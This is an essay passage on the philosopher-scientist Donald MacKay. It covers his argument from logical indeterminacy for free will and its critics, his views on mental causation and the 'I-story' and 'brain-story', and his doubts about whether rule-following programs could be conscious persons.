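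Suppose a juror has listened to the evidence and is about to acquit. Then a random event in one of his brain cells sets off others, and he votes to convict. Nobody could have predicted this, but he is surely less responsible for the vote than if it had followed from his thinking. MacKay argued that if the state of the brain before a choice reflects what the person is thinking, we should want the choice to be connected with that state. The connection guarantees that the person who chooses is the one who weighed the pros and cons.

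MacKay did allow chance a smaller role. Someone choosing a career cannot think of every relevant fact, and random events in the brain might affect which facts come to mind. The choice would be no less rational, even though the earlier state of the brain had not determined it. But he thought such randomness had more to do with originality than with freedom, and that it would, if anything, make us feel less in control.

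Eddington himself had seen the difficulty by 1939. In a passage quoted on the website Information Philosopher, he wrote that behaviour within the quantum limits does not depend on volition if it is wholly a matter of chance. If it is not wholly chance, he argued, the limits do not apply, because physicists calculate them on the assumption that the events are uncorrelated.

This is a strong case against putting a random event at the moment of choice, but it does not show that determinism is any better. A sceptic can agree that chance would not make the juror responsible, and add that a chain of causes that began before his birth would not either.

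### Is the prediction true?

C. J. F. Williams attacked the 1960 article in the journal *Analysis* that October. He agreed that the agent cannot rightly believe the prediction, but denied that this makes the prediction any less true. If Tom wrongly thinks that the bank is open, it is true that he is mistaken about this, although he cannot believe that he is without ceasing to be mistaken. Nobody would say that it is true for us and not for him.

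Norman reports that MacKay saw two differences between Tom's case and his own. MacKay's case is about the future, and it does not involve a mistake. Tom can look back and admit that he was wrong, but the agent who did not share the scientist's belief was not wrong about anything.

But some cases involve no mistake and are also about the future. "Tom will not think about elephants in the next minute" is very probably true, but telling Tom would make it false. If nobody tells him and he doesn't think about elephants, the prediction was true. The fact that telling him would have made it false doesn't show that he chose not to think about elephants.

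MacKay kept the word "true" for what everyone would be right to believe. He called the scientist's prediction "valid" for detached observers and "logically indeterminate" for the agent until after the choice. He was free to use the words this way, but doing so does not remove the critic's worry, because the scientist could seal his prediction in an envelope on Monday and the woman could open it on Saturday and read that she was going to resign.

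Williams added in 1961 that the agent is prevented from believing the prediction by a causal obstacle, not a logical one. The scientist's evidence is the state of her brain, and telling her the prediction changes that state. An astrologer who could read her decision in the stars could tell her without changing the stars. Williams is right about MacKay's scientist, but the difficulty does not come only from where the evidence is, because a woman who always did the opposite of what she was told she would do would make the astrologer's prediction false too.

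John Watkins accepted MacKay's conclusion that choices are undetermined, but disliked the idea that a statement could be true for one person and not for another. In 1971 he proposed, in effect, to write the conditions into the prediction, so that everyone could believe it. The woman can believe "if I do not hear of this, I shall resign". MacKay replied that such a statement hides how definite the scientist's position is, because the scientist expects her to resign, unconditionally. Even if she believes the statement, she also still has to make up her mind.

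In the same reply MacKay made what Coghill describes as an important concession, though MacKay did not regard it as one. He wrote that the agent has no reason to deny that a prediction exists of what he will choose and what he will believe at the time, and that distant observers are correct to believe it. If the agent thought he could falsify their secret expectations, "he would be deluding himself". This grants almost everything the critic wanted, since the critic claimed only that the scientist could know what the woman was going to do, not that the scientist could tell her.

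### Hasker on being unable to disbelieve

The American philosopher William Hasker pressed the point about causes furthest, in an exchange with MacKay in 1978. He suggested that the scientist should start with a rough prediction, calculate how hearing it would affect the agent, correct it, and repeat this until further corrections made no practical difference. That is how we could get from 14 to 16 in the breathing example. The method could work for many people, but not for the contrary chooser, because the prediction would flip between porridge and prunes for ever.

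Hasker then imagined a prediction that includes the agent's believing it. MacKay answered that the prediction would be false if the agent disbelieved it, so the agent is not unconditionally obliged to accept it. Hasker replied that the agent's brain makes disbelief impossible. He added that it is also logically possible for the agent to turn into a toad on hearing the prediction, but no one would take that into account.

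MacKay said that what the agent can in practice believe is irrelevant, and that he was asking only whether the prediction would be equally accurate if the agent did not believe it. He added that even if a scientist can predict behaviour without mentioning anyone's reasons, the reasons may still have had an effect. He is right about that, as the case of the pocket calculator showed. But if a man could not have disbelieved a prediction, he gains little freedom from the fact that he would not have been wrong to disbelieve it. Coghill notes that MacKay's own definition of freedom, in *The Clockwork Image*, requires the agent to be able to falsify the prediction if he knows of it.

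Hasker's last argument was that MacKay had made freedom too easy to prove. If logic alone rules out any detailed prediction of an agent's actions that meets MacKay's standard, then the absence of such predictions is a tautology, true whatever the world is like. It cannot show that anyone is free, because whether people are free and responsible is a substantial question about them.

The same difficulty arises with a simple machine. Suppose an electrician wires a lamp to a keypad so that it shows red when somebody types "green" and green when somebody types "red". Nobody can type in a correct prediction of the lamp's colour, even though the lamp is not free and anyone who has seen the wiring can write down a correct prediction and keep it private. Landsberg and Evans (1970), in *Free will in a mechanistic universe?*, similarly argued that a predictor inside a deterministic universe can face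 situations in which its own prediction is bound to defeat itself, and this limit is not specific to people. MacKay had already told Hume that a programmer could reproduce the logic of the situation in a computer, and relied instead on his view that only persons believe things. But in that case a person's freedom has to come from being able to believe and decide, and the paradox about predictions does not explain what that involves.

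Coghill thinks that MacKay's conclusion can still be rescued. He finds a slip in MacKay's use of "inevitable". Let B be the state of the agent's brain, A her action, and □ "necessarily". Determinism gives us

□(B → A),

which means that whenever her brain is in state B, she does A. It does not give us B → □A, which would mean that once her brain is in state B, A could not have failed to happen under any circumstances. Coghill therefore separates two cases. If the scientist keeps quiet, her brain is in state B and A follows. If he tells her, her brain is no longer in state B, nothing follows about A, and Coghill concludes that her future is open.

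The distinction is sound, but the conclusion does not follow from it. When the scientist tells her the prediction, her brain enters a new state, B′, and the same deterministic laws lead from B′ to one particular action. The scientist's old calculation no longer shows what that action is, but a second scientist, watching in silence, could work it out.

So the argument establishes a limit on what anyone can tell an agent, but it does not show that the agent could have chosen otherwise. The limit still matters to someone making a decision. The woman cannot settle whether to resign by looking up the answer, because anything she reads becomes one more thing to take into account. MacKay wrote in 1960 that for us "choosing is not something to be observed or predicted, but to be done", and this is a good reason for her not to wait and see what her brain will do. Fernandes's *Varieties of Epistemic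 Freedom* discusses later theories that also start from a gap between a person's evidence and her decision, and use it to explain why the decision appears free.

MacKay's definition of freedom contains another idea, which does not depend on the paradox. He said a choice is up to someone if it will not be made unless he makes it, and if he is in a position to make it. Both conditions can be met in a deterministic world. If the woman resigns because she has thought about the job and decided it is bad for her, her thinking made the difference, and she would have stayed if she had decided otherwise. Many philosophers think this is all the freedom responsibility requires. Those who disagree will say that earlier causes also settled what she would think, and they have no reason to change their minds just because nobody could have told her so in advance.

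## Mental causes, computers and later readers, 1978 to the present

If the woman's thinking made the difference to whether she resigned, then thoughts have effects in the physical world, which is awkward for MacKay. When she signs her letter of resignation, signals in her brain produce the nerve signals that contract the muscles of her hand. If the physical account is complete, every movement of the pen already has a sufficient physical cause. Her decision is then either a second cause, which the movement did not need, or not a cause at all, in which case it seems she would have signed whether or not she had decided to.

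### What deciding does

MacKay took up this question in the journal *Neuroscience* in 1978. The year before, Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles had defended dualism in *The Self and Its Brain*, arguing that mind and brain are separate things that act on each other. Popper compared the self to a pianist and the brain to a piano. In *Emergence and the mind* (1977), the philosopher Mario Bunge rejected dualism as unclear and untestable. He defended "emergentist materialism", which holds that the nervous system has properties a reduction would miss, but that the mind is not a separate thing.

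MacKay replied to all three in "Selves and Brains". He started from the fact that his deciding sometimes determines what his body does, which Norman quotes him as saying he "would be lying to deny". But he did not think this required a separate self that plays the brain as a pianist plays a piano. He argued that people can report some data about themselves from their own experience and observers can collect other data, but it does not follow that the two kinds of data are about two things.

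MacKay also accused Bunge of "hasty dogmatism" for dismissing rival theories in a line or two. Bunge answered in 1979 with a letter that Norman calls scathing. Norman suspects that Bunge resented the charge because it came from a man who wrote Christian books. Still, neither man believed in a separate mind or thought that reduction would do justice to mental life. But Bunge treated mental life as a function of the nervous system, while MacKay thought that it is the person who thinks and decides.

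The American brain scientist Roger Sperry wanted mental events to have more power than this. In *Mind-Brain Interaction* (1980), he argued that conscious experience emerges from brain activity and then controls it from above, as a wheel rolling downhill carries its atoms along with it. He also used the example of a television. Someone who knows all about its electronics cannot use that knowledge to explain why Mary struck John on channel 4, yet the programme determines how the electrons flow through the set.

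Sperry insisted that this control never interferes with the physics of the brain, which makes it hard to see what the control does. The motion of an atom in the rim of a wheel depends on where its neighbours are and the forces they exert on it. A physicist who knows all this can work out the atom's path without treating the wheel as an extra cause. Sperry answered that the laws for the parts leave out their spacing and timing. But physicists put these in whenever they apply the laws, because they cannot predict anything without them. So either the wheel's control is just the effect of how its atoms are arranged, which a reductionist can accept, or the ordinary laws fail to hold for the atoms, which Sperry denied.

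Sperry thought that MacKay had come round to his view. At a conference in 1964 MacKay had said that "no physical action waits on anything but another physical action", whereas by 1978, according to Sperry, he accepted that consciousness has effects. MacKay's reply, which Norman quotes, does not suggest that he had changed his mind. He cited his own papers from the 1950s for the rule that we should speak of causes only between events at the same level. He said the link between levels needed another name because it was "more intimate than that of cause-and-effect". *Commentary on Puccetti & Dykes*, a contribution to a separate debate about the brain, also cites work by MacKay from 1958 to support the idea that mental processes form causal chains at the level of meaning. MacKay had probably believed in mental causes all along, but not in ones that act on nerve cells from a higher level.

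In 1985, in another passage quoted by Norman, MacKay used a calculator solving an equation to distinguish physical explanations, which trace how force depends on force, from informational ones, which trace how form depends on form. Suppose someone enters x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and the calculator shows 2 and 3. An engineer can follow the currents that light up those digits. But if we ask why it shows 2 and 3 rather than 1 and 4, the useful answer is that the last number in the equation was 6, not 4. A calculator with very different circuits would have given the same result.

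The woman's signature depends on her decision in the same way. If she had decided to stay, her brain would have been in a different state and her hand would not have signed. Her brain activity embodies her decision, so the two are not competing causes. This is a good answer to the fear that deciding makes no difference. It does not explain why it should matter that she is conscious of deciding, since calculators solve equations without, as far as anyone knows, experiencing anything. Sperry was asking whether experience itself has effects beyond those of the accompanying nerve activity, and neither of MacKay's two kinds of cause gives it any.

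That year MacKay also used the example of an autopilot to comment on experiments by Benjamin Libet, who had recorded electrical changes in the brain just before people made voluntary movements. An autopilot controls a plane's height and speed through its circuits. It does not control the circuits, because without them there would be no autopilot. If people are like this, a woman controls her hand but not her brain cells, and we need not look for a moment when she begins to control her brain. The example fits awkwardly with MacKay's rule about levels, since the height of a plane is a physical fact. He would have to say that height enters the account of control as something the autopilot compares with a target.

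### The I-story and the brain-story

MacKay (1985), in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, named the two kinds of data the "I-story" and the "brain-story". He imagined them written down the two sides of a very long blackboard. The I-story lists everything you could truthfully report about your experience, such as "I believe that the cat is outside". The brain-story describes what your nerve cells are doing. Brain scientists assume that nothing in the I-story changes without a change in the brain-story.

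To show how strange this is, he imagined that a surgeon has put your brain in a container on a table in front of you, connected to your body by a long cord. You pick up a probe and start touching the objects on the table. Nothing odd happens until you touch your own brain, when you see flashes of light or have strange thoughts. If someone then blocked the nerve connections in the cord but kept the blood flowing, stimulating the same spot should still give you the same experiences.

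MacKay thought that no discovery about your brain could explain why it, out of everything in the universe, is connected with your experience in this way. He called this an "ontological mystery", a brute fact about what exists. His earlier examples involve no such mystery. Anyone who can read English sees why certain lamps spell OPEN, but someone who knew the full story of your brain and the full story of your experience would still not see why the two go together. Neither story includes the fact that they do, which is a problem for reductionists, because a complete brain-story would leave out something true and important. But MacKay can't explain the connection either, and comparing thoughts to chalk figures does not help.

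MacKay still thought that scientists could find out which brain activity matters for consciousness. He guessed that it was the activity of a "supervisory" system, which sets a person's goals and priorities and monitors itself. Damage to small areas deep in the brain can abolish consciousness, whereas surgeons can remove large parts of the outer layer and leave the patient conscious. He and his wife Valerie also studied patients whose surgeons had cut the fibres joining the two halves of the brain. The two halves could pursue conflicting goals and even hold a simple dialogue. But MacKay found no sign that the supervisory system had divided, so he saw no good reason to regard such a patient as two people.

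### Actors and programs

MacKay held that thinking belongs to the I-story, so people think and brains do not. He had said something similar about beliefs in 1960, and in 1962 he drew up a chart, which Norman reproduces. The first column is for Joe, who thinks, hopes and fears, and the second is for Joe's brain and body. The third is for a mass of wires and valves that organises behaviour like Joe's. The fourth, for the machine's counterpart to Joe, contains only question marks. Saying that the wires think puts the word in the wrong column, and so does saying that brain cells think. The rule therefore leaves open whether a machine could have a mind, but changes the question to whether there could be somebody whose thinking the machine embodies.

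In 1985 MacKay argued that the artificial intelligence programs of the day gave no reason to think that anyone was there. He gave the example of an actor, Bill Bloggs. When Bloggs plays Macbeth, the audience sees and hears Macbeth, but only one person is on the stage. Bloggs might also be a secret agent who hates classical music and has a large family, but poses as Joe, a bachelor who loves the classics. He can improvise as Joe and fool everyone he meets. Joe has a personality, but a census that counted both of them would be wrong. MacKay thought the same applied to a program that acts a part by following rules. A satisfying exchange of messages with it, he argued, no more proves that someone is there than a visit to a toy shop proves that Santa Claus exists.

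The comparison shows that a convincing performance need not create a second person besides the performer. But the performer is a person, and Joe can improvise only because Bloggs understands the conversation. With a program, we have to ask who is in Bloggs's position. It can hardly be the programmer, who need not be following the conversation when the machine answers. If it is the machine, the comparison doesn't settle whether the machine is conscious.

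MacKay did not think that all machines follow rules. A digital computer consults a rule to find out what to do next, but a slide rule makes what he called a physical experiment. On its scales, the distance from 1 to any number is proportional to that number's logarithm. To multiply 2 by 3, you set the 1 of one scale against the 2 of the other and read off the number opposite the 3. This adds the two lengths, and because

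log 2 + log 3 = log 6,

the answer is 6. Nobody has to look it up. MacKay believed that brains work partly in this way, since whether a nerve cell fires depends on the exact timing and layout of hundreds or thousands of incoming signals. He claimed that no finite set of rules is completely equivalent to such an experiment.

A pocket calculator multiplies far more accurately than anyone can read a slide rule, so even if he was right, it isn't clear why the small remaining difference should matter to consciousness. MacKay needed physical experiments only to show that his objection to programs does not apply to every machine. He did not say that such experiments make a thing conscious. The programs he had in mind worked wholly by rule. Today's language models learn from text, somewhat as his imaginary typewriter of 1952 did, but they usually run on digital hardware and so still follow rules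 in his sense.

MacKay concluded that there was "no technical reason to deny (or to assert)" that an artificial system could be the brain of a conscious person. He did not think Christians should object, because making such a system would be an artificial kind of procreation, which is not what theologians mean by creation.

### Whether MacKay committed his own fallacy

MacKay's treatment of programs looks very much like nothing buttery. A programmer can in principle list the rules that produced every line a program printed, and MacKay concludes that "mere rule-following" gives us no grounds for thinking that anyone is there. If we replace "rule-following" with "the firing of nerve cells", this becomes an argument he had opposed for over thirty years. He had himself compared valves with nerve cells in 1952.

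MacKay's best defence is that he was asking for evidence. Nothing buttery is a bad reason for rejecting a higher-level description, but we can avoid it without accepting every such description that somebody proposes. When MacKay discovered that his Morse message was a fly buzzing, he gave up the message because he no longer had any reason to believe in it. With people we have more to go on than behaviour, because each of us has an I-story and other people are built like us. With a program, behaviour was the only evidence, and Bloggs's impersonation of Joe shows that behaviour alone proves little.

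This supports the modest conclusion that nobody had shown the programs of 1985 to be conscious. But MacKay also called the claims made for them "derisory" and "nonsensical", which would be fair only if nothing that follows rules could be a person. Suppose physiologists found that nerve cells also follow rules, though very complicated ones. MacKay had always said that a complete mechanical account of the brain would not abolish the person, so he could not say that this finding would. Following rules therefore cannot by itself disqualify the program. His 1952 verdict, "not proven", fits his principles better.

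### Two people in conversation

MacKay thought that we cannot deduce that other people are conscious, so we commit ourselves to treating them as people. We are usually right, but we can be mistaken, as when someone asks a waxwork policeman for directions. In 1962 he had applied this reasoning to artefacts. If an artefact passed every test we could set and we still hesitated, he argued, our trouble would be "a failure of nerve", because no further evidence could logically settle the matter.

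MacKay also said that when two people really talk to each other, their joint future is indeterminate for both of them until they settle it between them. Suppose Ann and Bob are deciding where to go on holiday, and each revises their idea of what the other wants as they talk. A complete description of Bob's brain would have to include his picture of what Ann is thinking. If Ann read the description and believed it, her thinking would change, and Bob's picture would change when she next spoke. So there is no complete description of what they are about to do that either of them would have to accept regardless of what they thought of it.

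This extends logical indeterminacy from one person to two, and it has the same limits. A neighbour listening through the wall might still predict that the two will go to Spain. But it also means that the scientist who predicts that a woman will resign can do so only while he keeps out of her affairs. If he starts discussing the job with her, his own replies become part of what he has to predict, and he loses the detachment that made the prediction possible.

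MacKay thought that detachment could mislead scientists in another way. Someone who only observes people may stop seeing them as people, just as the man in charge of the scales at a boxing match might see the boxers only as "ponderous masses". He regarded this as an illusion that scientists could cure by changing their standpoint. This is a more sympathetic account of nothing buttery than his earlier ones, because he attributed the reductionist's mistake to keeping one standpoint for too long rather than to bad logic.

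He went on to say that we ultimately value people because only they can enter into what the philosopher Martin Buber called an I–Thou relationship, in which we address someone instead of examining something. Joint indeterminacy cannot be what makes this relationship valuable, because two chess programs predicting each other's moves would produce the same indeterminacy, and we would not value them for it. MacKay would have answered that the programs lack awareness, but then the value comes from awareness. His account of people who are alone also depends on awareness. He thought that we learn from others how to talk to ourselves, so a woman alone on an island can still take part in a dialogue, but she must already be conscious to do so.

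### Readers after his death

MacKay gave the Gifford Lectures, a Scottish series on natural theology, at Glasgow in late 1986 and died the following February. Valerie MacKay edited them as *Behind the Eye* (1991). *An I Behind the Eye* (1992), an essay review by the chemist Walter Thorson, praised the book for showing the science behind views that critics had often dismissed too quickly. Thorson was least convinced by a chapter in which MacKay suggested that new ideas might come from brain processes that are in some sense random. He thought this would permanently separate an idea's meaning from any scientific explanation of it, and that people who accused MacKay of "dualism" were referring to this separation.

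MacKay's 1952 paper contains a partial answer, since his typewriter struck keys at random but kept the sequences that made sense. In his work on divided brains, he used facts about the brain to help decide how many people there were, so he did not keep the two stories as far apart as Thorson feared. But Thorson also said that any fair critic must deal with the "unresolved nexus" between the stories, meaning whatever connects them. He was right about that, and MacKay had admitted as much when he called the connection a mystery.

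William Dembski attacked semi-materialism in an article of December 1990, from the opposite direction to the reductionists. *Response to William Dembski's "Converting Matter into Mind"* (Clark, 1991) quotes his main complaint, that "from God's perspective it trivializes man". Barclay protested that Dembski was accusing MacKay of the nothing buttery that MacKay himself had attacked. In *Conflating Matter and Mind*, Dembski (1991) admitted that he could have chosen some terms more carefully, but said that the substance of his case was unaffected.

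Even if the mind depends on the body, it does not follow that people are trivial. A will that leaves someone a house depends on ink, but nobody concludes that the bequest is worth no more than the ink. Dembski shares the reductionist's assumption that whatever depends on matter in this way is only matter.

A harder question for a Christian is what happens to such a mind when the body dies. MacKay accepted in 1985 that our experience in this world would stop, but argued that God could embody us again, much as someone could run a program on a new computer after the old one was destroyed. He saw that a copy which merely behaved like the dead man would not be enough. To show that the same person can return after a gap, he gave the example of Joe Snooks, who goes to bed and wakes up the next morning. But Joe wakes up with the same brain, so his case does not show how someone could survive losing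 it.

Norman compared MacKay with later philosophers, including Nancey Murphy, who defends non-reductive physicalism, the view that people are wholly physical but that we cannot reduce what is true of their minds to physics. Such philosophers have argued at length about whether minds act downwards on brains. Norman thought that MacKay's rule against speaking of causes between levels, if it is valid, would make that argument less pressing. It would certainly stop people from looking for the place where a decision acts on a nerve cell. But a philosopher could still ask, without mentioning causes between levels, whether the woman would have signed her letter if her brain had done the same things without her feeling anything.
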